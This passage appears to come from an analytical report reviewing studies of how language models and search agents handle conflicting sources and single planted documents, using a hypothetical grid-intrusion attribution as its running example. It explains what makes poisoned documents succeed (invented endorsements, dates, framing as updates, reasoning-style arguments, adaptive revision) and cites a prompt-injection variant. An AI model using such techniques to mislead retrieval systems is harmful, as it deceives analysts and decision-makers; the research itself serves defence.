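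In collections of about 25,000 words, GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025, stayed with English over Russian in 80 of 120 comparisons and with Russian over English in 6, so language decided 86 of the 120. The researchers write that language decided less than a tenth of cases, but they divided the count for one language pair by the comparisons for all ten pairs. Nearly all of the 12 models disfavoured Russian, and several favoured whichever language the question was in. An analyst who asks in English about an attack that the local press covered in Russian may therefore get an answer that leans towards a lone English-language report.

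One planted report could combine these cues by carrying a ministry's name, a recent date, a summary table and the analyst's own phrasing. None of these experiments tested such a report against a large majority. Schuster and colleagues did test the official label against a majority of two, and the models favoured the majority.

### Answers that leave out the conflict

A model can also give one answer without mentioning that the sources disagree. Schuster and colleagues tested for this by adding a third option, "Can't be answered". When the tables had no sources, this was the sensible choice because nothing distinguished the two versions, but seven of the 13 models gave it an average probability below 3%. Qwen2.5-32B gave it the highest average probability, 59.4%, which fell to 45.8% when the tables had sources.

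Östling and Kurfalı also found that models rarely report a contradiction, in a task closer to ordinary use. Each model answered 2,400 questions at each of two collection lengths about contradictory sentences in two different languages. GPT-5.2 gave a single name every time in collections of about 1,000 words, and gave both names 13 times in the longer collections. None of the 12 models gave both names more than 23 times at either length.

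The models omitted the conflict partly because the prompt told them to answer with only the full name. When the researchers removed that instruction, GPT-5.2 gave both names for 1,113 of 3,000 questions on the short collections (37%), and the smaller GPT-5-nano did so for 12%. Most answers still omitted the conflict, although a person could read the texts in a few minutes.

For models that can reason before answering, the researchers used the lowest effort setting, and they caution that the results may not hold at the highest. They cite another study in which leading models were allowed to reason and told to look for contradictions, and found about 60% of the ones that had been inserted. Asking a chatbot a quick question is closer to the first set-up than the second. An analyst could get closer to the second by explicitly asking which reports disagree.

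A longer summary has room to mention both sides, so it needs a different measure. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, propose one that works in three steps. A language model splits the summary into single claims. It then compares each claim with each source document and marks the document as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. A claim is in conflict if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it. The first score, CS-C, is the share of claims in conflict. The second, CS-R, takes for each claim

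contradicting documents / (supporting documents + contradicting documents)

and averages the result over all claims. Lower is better on both. In a test on 2,293 claims with known answers, the method judged correctly whether the documents conflicted in about 93% of cases.

In the grid example, the scores show why hiding a disagreement is a separate fault from choosing the wrong side. If the summary says only "State A carried out the intrusion", nine reports support it and one contradicts it. Its CS-C is 1, the worst possible score, even though the attribution is right. Naming State B instead also gives a CS-C of 1. Only CS-R differs, at 0.1 for State A and 0.9 for State B, and if the nine reports were mistaken, the wrong answer would get the better CS-R. A sentence saying that nine reports name State A and one names State B can score zero, because every report supports part of it.

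A summary that names the wrong state misleads the reader about the attack. If it names the right state but omits the tenth report, the reader gets a false picture of the evidence and loses the reason to check whether the nine are independent or who published the tenth. The same omission would have hidden CERT Polska's honest dissent about the Polish attack. A summary has to include the conflict, the nine-to-one split, and the fact that an unknown company wrote the dissenting report.

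Liu and colleagues used the scores to test GPT-5.4-Mini, GPT-5.4-Nano and Qwen3-32B. They took 100 contested topics, gave each model web pages from both sides and asked for a three-paragraph report. On average, 50 to 56% of the claims in the reports were in conflict, depending on the model and the prompt. Instructions to hedge, name sources and point out disagreements barely helped. The most detailed instructions lowered the share of conflicting claims from 51.3% to 50.2% for GPT-5.4-Mini but raised it from 53.9% to 55.8% for Qwen3-32B.

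Those figures probably exaggerate the problem. If a report gives both sides' views in consecutive sentences, the method may count them as conflicting claims, although a reader would see a fair account of the dispute. Liu and colleagues suggest that this may be why the detailed instructions appeared to have so little effect. The scores also treat all documents as equally reliable, so a conflict with a fabricated page counts as much as one with a court ruling.

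Pointing out conflicts between sources can improve a model's answers. In another test, Liu and colleagues had models answer two-option questions from ten Google results, then showed them the conflicts the method had found and asked them to answer again. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 84.85% to 88.96%, and three other models gained between 1 and 2.5 percentage points. But one model, which had correctly answered that Singapore bans importing and selling chewing gum but not chewing it, switched to the wrong answer after seeing the conflict, because several official-looking pages said that chewing was illegal too.

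## Experiments with a single planted document

When ordinary sources disagree, models usually follow the claim that appears more often. Researchers who study attacks write a false document to mislead a model and add it to a collection. The attack success rate is the share of cases in which the model gives the answer the researchers chose.

Early attacks also relied on planting multiple documents. PoisonedRAG, which Zou, Geng and colleagues presented in 2025, added several false ones to the collection for each question. *TRIS* (2026), a paper on a defence against such attacks, reports that five per question were enough for a success rate above 90%. Many of these test systems pass only five documents to the model, so five planted ones can displace every honest source. Such a success rate is therefore little help in predicting the effect of one false report among nine honest ones. More recent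 experiments limit the attacker to a single document.

### A false article at the top of the search results

In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) built a small imitation of the web so that they could control everything an agent found there. They had GPT-5 write 15,476 articles for 77 invented websites, set in four separate fictional worlds with their own laws, companies and events. They designed 43% of the sites to have low credibility. True facts appeared in several articles, while a planted claim typically appeared in only one. The researchers also asked GPT-5 each question four times without search and dropped those it answered correctly at least twice. That left 587 questions that an agent had to answer from what it read, as it would with news from last week.

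The agent had up to 100 rounds in which it could search for articles or open and read them. Each search returned the title, web domain and a short extract for ten articles. In the normal condition, the search engine ranked articles by relevance. In the other condition, Shah and Ozgur placed one false article, written for that question, at the top of the first search's results and left every truthful article available.

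One question was about the maximum fine for running an unlicensed AI agent in financial markets. At least four articles gave the correct figure, $2.5 million. The false article, from a site with low credibility, gave $8.7 million. It cited an invented review and attributed the lower figure to an early draft of the law.

Six OpenAI models answered every question ten times in each condition, which produced 70,440 answers. Claude Opus 4.1, a model from another company, compared these with the correct answers.

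| Model | Correct, normal search | Correct, false article first | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% | 72% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% | 65% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% | 86% |
| o4-mini | 0.3% | 0.0% | – |
| o1-mini | 0.0% | 0.0% | – |

The false article was the only planned difference between the conditions, so it very likely caused the falls in accuracy. Those falls don't measure how often the agents repeated the article's claim, because a wrong answer could also be a different error or a failure to answer. Claude had instructions to flag answers that matched a planted claim, but the paper gives no rate for these matches. The results for the two smallest models can't be used to judge the effect of a planted document, because these models failed almost every question without one. Their scores may be that low because they had trouble with the search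 tools.

People did far better than the models in a small comparison. Shah and Ozgur gave 50 questions from one of the four worlds to human participants, who used the same search tool and did not know which condition they were in. They answered 98% correctly in the normal condition and 93% when the false article was placed first. The sample is too small for a general comparison of people and models, and 93% of 50 isn't a whole number, so the paper must have left out some detail of the scoring. Participants also saw each question twice, once in each condition, and may have remembered their earlier answer. The result does show that the truthful articles contained enough information to answer most of the questions.

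The participants and the agents were both warned that some articles might be plausible but false. Shah and Ozgur write that they avoided special instructions on judging sources, but in the prompt they print, they tell the agent to be sceptical, warn it of fabrications and recommend comparing several sources. This general warning was not enough to protect the agents.

Nor did the agents' stated confidence reveal the problem. Each answer came with a confidence between 0 and 100%, which stayed high as accuracy collapsed. The researchers measured the mismatch with the expected calibration error. This sorts answers into ten bands by stated confidence and computes

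error = Σ (share of answers in band) × |accuracy in band − average confidence in band|

If a model claimed 90% confidence in every answer and got 18% right, its error would be 72 percentage points. The error rose for all four models that could do the task. An analyst who relied on stated confidence to choose which answers to check would therefore have missed many of the wrong ones.

OpenAI has since replaced all six models. The newest of the six, GPT-5, dates from August 2025, and the company had reached GPT-5.6 by 2026. The results show how a vulnerable agent fails, but they can't be used to estimate a current agent's failure rate.

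### Whether the agents read the truthful articles

A planted report can mislead an agent if the agent gives it more weight than the honest reports, if it displaces them from the search results, or if the agent stops searching before reaching them. Displacement explains little here, because the false article only pushed the others down by one place in a list of ten, and the agent could search again without limit.

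Shah and Ozgur recorded each search and each article the agent opened, which shows whether it had read the truthful articles before answering. On the question about the fine, GPT-4o searched once, read the false article but none of the truthful ones, and answered $8.7 million with 90% confidence. In some of its runs on the same question, GPT-5 read five or six articles, including truthful ones, and still answered $8.7 million.

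The paper doesn't report how often each of these happened, but some of its figures limit the possibilities. With the false article present, GPT-5 used a tool at least five times in 62% of cases and was correct in 18.2%. Even if every correct answer came from one of these longer searches, GPT-5 still searched this long and got the answer wrong in 62 − 18.2 = 43.8% of cases. This is more than half of the 81.8% it got wrong, so stopping after the first article can't account for most of its errors. The same calculation for o3 gives at least 25% of cases, or about 30% of its errors, so searches that ended early could account for a larger share of o3's errors.

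The agent could use a tool five times without opening a truthful article, since some or all of those uses could be searches. But each search displayed extracts from up to ten articles, so the agent had probably seen some sign of the disagreement. Some of these errors were unrelated to the false article, because GPT-5 got 34.9% of its answers wrong without it.

The conflict barely changed how much the agents searched. GPT-5 averaged 6.45 tool uses in the normal condition and 6.61 with the false article, whereas an analyst who found a contradiction would normally look for more evidence. More searching would not always have helped. In one case, GPT-5 used its tools 162 times trying to put a series of regulatory events in order and still got the order wrong. In another, o1 used its tools ten times and replied that the data was incomplete, although several articles contained the answer.

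A log of opened documents would have exposed GPT-4o's mistake about the fine. It would have made GPT-5's look like careful work.

### One planted document among five

The agents in *Synthetic Web* chose what to read. In a simpler RAG system, the search passes a fixed number of documents to the model, usually five in these experiments. The attacker adds one document per question and hopes the search selects it.

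In *One Shot Dominance*, Chang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested AuthChain, an attack of this kind, on 100 questions from each of three public sets: Natural Questions (questions people typed into Google), MS-MARCO (questions people typed into Bing), and HotpotQA (questions that require combining facts from two Wikipedia articles). They counted the attack as successful if the false answer appeared anywhere in the model's reply, so a reply that mentioned both answers would also count.

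The attack worked on all six models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, two sizes of Llama 3, and DeepSeek-V3. Its average success rate was 87.0% on HotpotQA, 81.5% on MS-MARCO and 77.8% on Natural Questions. PoisonedRAG, when limited to one document on the same questions, averaged between 45% and 60%. Both attacks got their document into the context for more than 90% of questions, so most of the difference came from how the models used it.

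The planted document usually shared the context with four others, but these may not all have contradicted it. A search can return a page about the right person or place that never mentions the disputed fact. The headline success rates therefore don't measure how often one document overrides four that contradict it.

In a further experiment in the same paper, Chang and colleagues controlled this directly, using 118 questions that GPT-3.5 could answer from its training alone. For each question, they made a plain false document by replacing the correct answer in a genuine one, and a second version that added an institution's endorsement and a recent date. They then tested contexts with one, two and three truthful documents for each false one (a half, two thirds and three quarters truthful). The table gives the attack success rate.

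| Model | False document | Half truthful | Two thirds truthful | Three quarters truthful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Plain | 37.6% | 14.5% | 7.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | With endorsement and date | 71.7% | 52.1% | 47.0% |
| GPT-4 | Plain | 41.1% | 16.2% | 16.8% |
| GPT-4 | With endorsement and date | 55.4% | 40.2% | 42.9% |
| GPT-4o | Plain | 17.9% | 7.6% | 2.5% |
| GPT-4o | With endorsement and date | 55.5% | 43.5% | 46.1% |

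These figures explain much of the apparent disagreement between studies of majorities and studies of attacks. GPT-4o followed the majority almost every time when the false document was plain, but it followed a false document with an invented endorsement nearly half the time, even though it could probably have answered correctly without the documents. For GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the false document's success rate also stopped falling as the share of truthful documents rose from two thirds to three quarters. The experiment ended at three quarters, so whether the rate would stay near 45% with nine truthful documents is unknown.

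Other material in the context can weaken the attack. When Chang and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 three rounds of conversation on the topic before the question, AuthChain's success rate fell from 90% to 61% on HotpotQA. On the other two datasets, it fell from 74% to 54% and from 74% to 57%. They suggest that the conversation may have supplied evidence for the right answer.

In *ToxicRAG*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a newer attack on four small models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen. The attack's success rates were 86 to 91% on Natural Questions, 74 to 80% on HotpotQA and 61 to 63% on MS-MARCO. In the same set-up, AuthChain's rates were 80 to 83%, 67 to 70% and 53 to 61% respectively, and PoisonedRAG's with one document were 22 to 46%.

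The collections in this experiment were much easier to poison than a real one. For Natural Questions, Lu and colleagues kept only 115 to 127 honest passages for all 100 questions and added 100 planted documents. With little more than one honest passage per question, the planted document had very little competition. On average, planted documents filled nearly half of the five places in the context. However, this includes documents planted for other questions, which would not have supported the false answer. The HotpotQA collection had two honest passages per question.

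The MS-MARCO test was harder, with 9,139 honest passages. At least one planted document reached the context for only 66% of questions, and those contexts held about one planted document on average. The attack still succeeded on 61 to 63% of all questions, so the models seem to have followed the planted text almost every time it reached the context, even with about four other passages beside it. It is again unclear how many of those passages gave the correct answer.

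The small differences between the two attacks' success rates are weak evidence that one works better than the other. Lu and colleagues ran each test once, and their loading software did not guarantee that every attack was tested on the same questions. They also report a later run of ToxicRAG on Natural Questions, with apparently the same model, search system and settings, that had a success rate of 71%, compared with 88% in the main results. That 17-point gap is larger than any of ToxicRAG's leads over AuthChain.

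### How much rank matters

*Synthetic Web* tested its false article only in first place, so its results can't show how much of the harm came from the high rank and how much from the article's content. Shah and Ozgur hypothesise that agents treat a high rank as a sign of reliability. They also describe first place as giving a "lower bound on vulnerability", but an upper bound seems more likely for a single article of this kind, since it would probably do less harm further down the list, where an agent might never open it.

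Lu and colleagues' results show that ranking a planted document first is neither necessary nor sufficient for an attack to succeed. On Natural Questions, PoisonedRAG put a planted document first for 90% of questions and succeeded in 30 to 46% of cases, while ToxicRAG put one first for only 47% of questions and succeeded in 86 to 91%. The document's content evidently mattered more than a few places in the list.

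Rank may still matter for a given text. The same researchers tested ToxicRAG with four search systems. On Natural Questions, a planted document came first for 39%, 41%, 65% and 73% of questions, and the corresponding success rates were 68%, 71%, 79% and 79%. The other two question sets had a similar but less regular pattern. Changing the search system also changes which honest passages reach the model, so part of the increase could come from weaker opposing evidence. The first-place figures also include planted documents written for other questions.

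Search rank and position in the prompt are separate factors. In Carletti and colleagues' tests with two sources, the later one in the prompt tended to have more influence. An agent that reads search results in order may instead favour the top one, because it can stop after reading it. For the ten grid reports, ranking first would matter most if the agent tends to answer after opening one document. If all ten reports are in the context, these experiments give little reason to expect rank to decide the attribution.

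### What makes the documents persuasive

The best evidence is on apparent authority, because Chang and colleagues compared plain documents with endorsed ones. When three-quarters of the documents were truthful, an invented endorsement and date raised GPT-4o's error rate from 2.5% to 46.1%. Chang and colleagues added both at once, so their separate effects are unknown. Schuster and colleagues found a much weaker effect for the name of a source, as two copies of a social media post were enough to override a government's version. Their models saw only a name above a table, whereas Chang and colleagues' documents included details of who had confirmed the answer and when, which may have given the models something closer to a reason to believe it.

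A document can also have more influence if it connects every part of the question to the answer, because the model doesn't have to assemble the evidence from fragments. Chang and colleagues rewrote truthful documents in this form and set them against false ones. When three quarters of the documents were false, the rewriting raised the three GPT models' average accuracy from about 73% to 83%, so honest writers can benefit from completeness too. Accuracy was surprisingly high even before the rewriting, given that only one document in four was truthful, perhaps because the models already knew many of the answers.

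ToxicRAG's documents are written as updates. They present the usual answer as once correct, then describe invented events that changed it. This makes the honest sources look outdated, so the model no longer has to choose between believing one document and several. The false article about the fine similarly traced the correct figure to an early draft. If the tenth grid report said that the other nine relied on a preliminary finding that investigators had since withdrawn, the model would have a reason to discount all nine together. A reader using Bayes' rule would face the same difficulty, because the claim, if true, would mean that all nine reports rest on one discredited finding.

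A system can't reject every document that takes this form, because honest updates such as CERT Polska's follow-up report take it too. The difference is whether anyone else can confirm the events that supposedly prompted the update.

All of these attacks include specific details, whether precise figures, named studies or dated decisions. None of the experiments removed only these details, so their separate effect is unknown. The number of invented endorsements seems to matter little, since the success rate hardly changed when Lu and colleagues varied the number of authorities they requested for each document between 5 and 25.

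*The Facade of Truth* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied the effect of false evidence revised until it no longer conflicts with the model's existing knowledge. The researchers created false claims from real news articles, some blatant and some subtle, and had seven model configurations rate their belief in each claim from 1 to 5. First drafts of supporting evidence had little effect. GPT-5's average belief in the subtlest claims fell slightly, from 1.94 without evidence to 1.72. After three rounds of revision to remove obvious flaws in the evidence, the average rose to 3.91. A single piece of revised evidence raised GPT-5's belief scores by 85.4%.

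That percentage is a change in a score, not a success rate. The models also saw no truthful reports alongside the fabricated ones, so the study can't show whether one polished document would outweigh several truthful ones. Raising one's belief is partly reasonable when there is no opposing evidence, and human experts also judged 89.5% of the evidence credible. The case resembles a data void, a question on which little reliable material exists to contradict a false source. A planted document could be in this position in the first hours after an intrusion, before the grid operator or any government has reported.

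The change in belief also affected the models' advice. Wan and colleagues asked 800 questions that a worried user might ask, such as whether to get vaccinated, and GPT-5 changed 29% of its recommendations after seeing the false evidence. It often replaced cautious advice with riskier advice. In intelligence work, the equivalent would be a recommendation to respond to State B before anyone had confirmed its role.

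The evidence so far suggests that step-by-step reasoning does not help models notice such tricks. On Wan and colleagues' subtlest claims, Qwen-Turbo had a belief score of 4.05 with reasoning on and 3.36 with it off. The researchers suggest that reasoning models give too much weight to whether the evidence is internally consistent.

*AdversarialCoT* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested single planted documents that present a false argument in the style of the model's own reasoning. The study compared an ordinary 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with a version trained on the output of a reasoning model, using 100 MS-MARCO questions and five retrieved documents. A planted document containing a prompt injection, an instruction to ignore the other documents and give a certain answer, succeeded 65% of the time on the ordinary model and 32% on the reasoning version. The false argument worked about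 equally well on both, succeeding 72% of the time on the ordinary model and 74% on the reasoning version.

The attack also worked on larger reasoning models. Depending on the question set, its success rate was 71 to 80% on Qwen3 and 52 to 71% on GLM-4.5. But Song and colleagues allowed the attacker to question the target system, read its reasoning and revise the document up to three times. Without those revisions, the rates were 34 to 47% on Qwen3 and 21 to 39% on GLM-4.5. Someone who plants a report for an intelligence agency would rarely have access to the agency's system, although they might practise on a public model and hope that the document also works on the agency's.

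### Accepting the false claim or giving no answer

Most of these studies count an attack as successful only if the model gives the false answer. *The Web Doesn't Sit Still* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes that outcome from one in which the model detects a contradiction it can't resolve and declines to answer. The experiment also covers newer models: Qwen-Turbo, Qwen3-Max, DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi-K2.5 and GLM-5.1. The last two date from 2026, though their developers have already released successors.

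The models worked as search agents over a collection of 197 million web pages, and each search returned five results. The researchers added a forged document to the candidates at every search, but it was returned only if it ranked high enough. Shah and Ozgur, in contrast, had guaranteed that their document would appear at the top of the first list of results. The researchers used 100 questions from each of three sets that require combining several facts: HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue.

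Wang and colleagues tested three attacks: AuthChain, a simpler attack that only swaps the answer in real documents, and a new attack that adapts its strategy to earlier failures. A language model classified each agent's record by whether the agent had accepted the forged document as evidence or had given up because of the conflict. Two people and two other models checked a sample of 100 of these classifications, and each agreed with 96 or 97. The table shows results from before the researchers updated the agents' defences, averaged over all 15 combinations of model and question set. For the adaptive attack, it shows the first round.

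| Attack | Correct and not influenced | Accepted the false document | Gave no answer because of the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | – | – |
| Swapped answer | 64% | 9% | 12% |
| AuthChain | 41% | 51% | 5% |
| Adaptive attack | 20% | 27% | 48% |

The adaptive attack left far fewer answers intact than AuthChain did. Its main effect was to stop the agents from answering questions they could usually answer without it. If the researchers had counted only accepted documents, the attack would have looked about half as effective as AuthChain.

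The models failed in different ways under the adaptive attack. Qwen-Turbo accepted the false document in 51% of cases and gave no answer in 21%, while the other four models together accepted it in 21% and gave no answer in 55%. Noticing a contradiction is better than accepting the false document, but it did not usually lead these agents to the correct answer.

A model's refusal to answer would help someone who planted a document only to delay a response to State A. Wang and colleagues counted refusals as damage because their questions had known answers, but when the evidence on an analyst's question is close to balanced, giving no verdict may be right.

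Results for AuthChain suggest that newer systems resist it better but remain vulnerable. On HotpotQA, the only question set used in both studies, the older models tested by Chang and colleagues gave the false answer 87% of the time on average. The five newer models tested by Wang and colleagues accepted the false document in 28 to 58% of cases, with GLM-5.1 the most resistant. The studies also differed in other ways. The newer models could search repeatedly, the collection was different, and Wang and colleagues counted an accepted document even if the final answer was right.

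Other features of the set-up could also have raised or lowered the rates. The researchers switched off the models' extended reasoning. They also gave the forged document an advantage in the search by adding the question to its text when they calculated similarity. Some strategies in the adaptive attack describe a group of false documents that support one another, so that attack's results are weaker evidence about a single document than AuthChain's.

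Knowledge from training appears to have protected the models. Wang and colleagues also tested two of them without search, which roughly measures how many answers they had already learned.

| Model and question set | Correct without search | Accepted AuthChain's document |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max, HotpotQA | 74% | 47% |
| Qwen3-Max, 2WikiMultihopQA | 52% | 55% |
| Qwen3-Max, MuSiQue | 25% | 65% |
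| GLM-5.1, HotpotQA | 70% | 28% |
| GLM-5.1, 2WikiMultihopQA | 53% | 49% |
| GLM-5.1, MuSiQue | 30% | 52% |

For both models, the false document succeeded more often on the question sets where the model had learned fewer of the answers in training. These six figures don't prove that the missing knowledge was the cause, because the sets also differ in difficulty and in how much genuine material the search could find. But the pattern fits the rest of the evidence, and it is a bad sign for attribution, because a model's training data contains nothing about a new intrusion.

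## Tests on cyber-threat and intelligence reports

Most of the experiments so far used general-knowledge questions, invented companies or fictional laws. A direct test of the grid example would give a model many consistent reports about an attack, add one planted report that blames a different state, and count how often the model's answer changes. Four studies of cyber-threat material each test part of this, but none of them counts those changes.

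*Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma, 2025) asked models to identify the culprit from real reports, one report at a time. *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Meng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) covered a wide range of tasks, including some with false flags and conflicting reports. *ARBITRA* (Jin and Shin, 2026) put false statements into real reports but asked about attack methods, not culprits. In *The Attribution Story of WhisperGate* (Adamov and Carlsson, 2025), ChatGPT named a different culprit after more reports were added to its context, but those reports were genuine.

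### Naming the culprit when nobody is deceiving the model

Models sometimes name the wrong group even when they read a single honest report. Mezzi and colleagues tested three models, all now old, on 350 reports about campaigns by 86 hacking groups. The reports averaged 3,009 words, whereas earlier tests had mostly used sentences or short paragraphs. For each report, the model had to give the group responsible, the campaign's start date, the software flaws the attackers exploited and how they gained access. With no worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o named the right group 87% of the time, and Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2 did so 89% of the time.

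The researchers say this happens because a report on one campaign often mentions other groups that have used the same methods. In one example, a model extracted everything correctly from a single paragraph but returned more than one group when given the whole report. An honest report on the grid intrusion might likewise mention that State B once used similar malware, and a model could mistake that background for an accusation. A direct test would need to measure such errors before adding the planted report, to avoid counting mistakes the model makes anyway as effects of that report.

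Worked examples in the prompt lowered the models' accuracy on group names to between 82% and 84%. Further training on part of the collection lowered it to 68% for GPT-4o and Mistral and 80% for Gemini.

In the same study, the models also had to name each group's country, given the group's name and a description of it but no threat report. GPT-4o was right for 70% of the groups and Mistral for 78%. If the two kinds of error were unrelated, GPT-4o would both identify the group from a report and recall its country correctly about 61% of the time (0.87 × 0.70). Real reports often name the country, so this is a rough estimate for reports that don't.

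Mezzi and colleagues then ran the same prompts ten times, with the models' randomness set to its minimum. The estimated range for accuracy on group names was never wider than two percentage points, but this range describes only the overall score. If a model gets one report right in one run and a different one right in the next, its score stays the same even though two of its attributions have changed. Testing whether individual attributions are stable would require comparing the answers for each report across runs.

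The models' confidence was also a poor guide to their accuracy. The researchers calculated GPT-4o's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the words of its answer, instead of asking it for a number as Shah and Ozgur did. The expected calibration error for group names was 16 percentage points, and it rose to 25 after further training. The researchers call the models overconfident, but overconfidence alone can't explain the 16 points. Confidence can't exceed 100%, so a model that is right 87% of the time and always overconfident would have an error of at most 13 points. If the 87% and the 16 points cover the same answers, GPT-4o must also have been underconfident about some correct names, which an automatic system that discards low-confidence answers would have thrown away.

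Meng and colleagues tested a more guided form of attribution, giving the model a list of candidate groups and asking which best matched the observed methods. On about 2,100 such questions, GPT-5 was right 89% of the time, Gemini 2.5 82% and Claude Sonnet 4 65%. Seven models built for security work scored between 41% and 77%, all below GPT-5. The task measures whether a model can match evidence to a known profile, and a planted report would supply false evidence.

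### False flags and reports that disagree

In about 900 further questions, Meng and colleagues asked the models whether a trace was intentionally misleading, such as text in a program that imitates another group's tools. GPT-5 had the highest F1 score (0.679), followed by Llama 3.1 70B (0.672). The other general-purpose models scored between 0.436 and 0.547, and the security models between 0.286 and 0.582.

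How good these scores are depends on how many of the traces were false flags. If half were, a program that always answered "yes" would have a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, giving an F1 of 2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1) ≈ 0.667. GPT-5's score would then be barely higher than that program's.

GPT-5 did much better at judging who had published a claim. The team asked models to score sources as reliable, such as a security company's advisory, or suspect, such as an anonymous text-sharing site. The probability that GPT-5 ranked a random reliable source above a random suspect one was 0.912, where guessing would give 0.5. The tenth grid report would be harder to judge than an anonymous posting because it looks like a company's technical analysis. A model that accepts the company as genuine has to find the fault in the evidence itself, and the false-flag results suggest that models are much weaker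 at that.

The study also classified the models' failures by cause. Conflicting reports were the most common cause for general-purpose models, at 25.44%, compared with 18.77% for security models. These figures cover every task in the study, including predicting attacks and recommending repairs, and one failure could have several causes. They show that honest disagreement between reports often accompanies errors, but not how often it changes which culprit a model names.

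Several individual cases do concern who carried out the attack. In one, a security model called Cyber-Zero combined several inconsistent feeds about the same incident and linked the activity to both TA577 and TA551, which are separate hacking groups. A comparable answer about the grid would be that States A and B carried out the intrusion together, a claim found in none of the ten reports. Experiments that search for the false name anywhere in the reply, as Chang and colleagues' did, would count that answer as a success for the attacker. An analyst might find it more damaging than an answer naming only the wrong state, because it would suggest an alliance.

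In a second case, an attribution system wrongly attributed two separate intrusions to one group. Both intrusions used the same publicly available attack script and briefly shared internet addresses from the same hosting company, but their payloads and targets differed. Closer inspection showed that one group had deliberately imitated the other's working rhythm and some of its technical patterns, which is close to a successful false flag.

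The third case concerns the 2023 attacks on MOVEit, a file-transfer program. A model attributed them to a group called Silence because of a malware downloader, although later evidence pointed only to another group, Cl0p. The model followed the older claim, whereas in ToxicRAG models followed documents written to look like updates. Meng and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate types of failure, so the cases don't show how often each type occurs.

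The team reduced these failures most by changing the retrieved material the model received. For conflicting reports, the changes included grouping passages by source or by claim. In general-purpose models, such changes cut the share of failures from conflicting reports from 25.44% to 6.82%. Instructions about how to reason cut it to 14.56%, and both together cut it to 4.15%.

Grouping reports by claim might backfire in the grid example. It would put nine reports in one bundle and the planted report in another, giving the model two rival claims side by side. The shared tables in Schuster and colleagues' tests suggest that the claim blaming State A could then lose the advantage of repetition.

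### False statements inside a threat report

Of the tests on real threat reports, Jin and Shin's comes closest to testing a planted claim. They had models read a whole report and list the attackers' techniques by their codes in MITRE's catalogue. They then altered 31 reports. In one version, they inserted plausible statements, written by a language model in an analyst's style, that mentioned the same malware, group or campaign but credited it with techniques that were not among the correct answers. In another, they mixed in sentences from unrelated threat reports.

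The table shows precision, the share of the listed techniques that were correct. ARBITRA is the researchers' own system.

| System | Original reports | With contradictory statements | With sentences from other reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 34.1% | 28.4% | 28.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 33.5% | 26.6% | 27.8% |
| ARBITRA | 72.2% | 66.2% | 65.7% |

The contradictory statements reduced GPT-5.5's precision by about a fifth. This drop is far smaller than the one Shah and Ozgur saw when they put a false article first in a search, but the tasks are too different for a direct comparison. A model can add a false technique to a list and still keep all the true ones, whereas an attribution usually names one culprit, so accepting a false name means dropping the right one.

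The fall in precision also doesn't measure how often the models accepted an inserted claim. GPT-5.5 found fewer of the correct techniques too, 51.2% instead of 56.1%, so the false statements partly distracted it from true material. Its precision was already low on the original reports, where two thirds of the techniques it listed were not among the correct answers.

The false statement in this experiment also had the advantage of being part of a genuine report, so checking the publisher could not expose it. The tenth grid report is a separate planted document, so a careful reader can check its publisher, provided the system keeps publishers' names.

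In ARBITRA, three small OpenAI models, each further trained on threat reports, first read the whole report and list the techniques they find. The system accepts any technique that all three list. For each of the others, the models then write arguments for and against its presence, with evidence from the report. Another model scores the arguments, and a formula combines these scores into a final score for the technique, starting from a neutral 0.5. The system accepts the technique if that final score is at least 0.5.

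The contradictory statements reduced ARBITRA's precision by 8.3% and GPT-5.5's by 20.6%. The debate may explain little of that difference, since one of ARBITRA's three models lost only 6.3% working alone. Averaged over all the altered versions, including one that reworded true evidence to make it harder to recognise, ARBITRA lost 7.0%, while its three models lost between 7.5% and 10.4% on their own. The debate made the answers more accurate overall, but with only 31 reports, these gaps are too small to show that it also made them more robust. The further training also used reports from the same collection as the test, which probably helped.

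Another of the three models had to find an exact quotation in the report before it accepted a technique. Its precision fell from 60.5% to 50.2% when Jin and Shin mixed in text from other reports, because the added sentences gave it real quotations about the wrong attack. Requiring every attribution to quote its evidence would have the same weakness with the tenth grid report, which contains many quotable details about State B.

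### Changing the culprit by adding reports

WhisperGate was a destructive attack on Ukrainian government systems on 13 January 2022. The attackers posed as Polish hackers in messages on defaced government websites. According to Adamov and Carlsson, ESET attributed the attack to Sandworm with varying degrees of confidence, CrowdStrike noted a resemblance to Sandworm's earlier malware, and they had blamed Sandworm in their own previous work. In September 2024, US prosecutors charged five members of a different unit of Russian military intelligence, Unit 29155, which security companies call Ember Bear. If the charges are right, several honest analysts reached the same wrong conclusion from similar evidence.

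Adamov and Carlsson gave ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, a file of technical traces and technique codes from the attack. The file named no hacking group. They asked for the five most likely culprits, with a percentage for each. They then added intelligence reports about Ember Bear to the context and got a second answer.

| Group | Traces only | With reports on Ember Bear |
|---|---|---|
| Ember Bear | Not listed | 85% |
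| Sandworm | 80% | 75% |
| APT29 | 70% | 65% |
| Gamaredon | 65% | 55% |
| Wizard Spider | 60% | 60% |
| Lazarus Group | 55% | Not listed |

The researchers take this as a sign that a model can attribute attacks correctly if it has enough background. The change from absent to first place is large, but the trial can't show why it happened. ChatGPT began its second answer by treating the new reports as information linking the traces to Ember Bear, so it may have taken the answer from the reports without comparing the evidence. To check, the researchers would have needed to add reports about Sandworm or Gamaredon instead and see whether those groups also moved to first place. If they did, someone planting a document could get the same effect with well-chosen background material that never mentions the attack.

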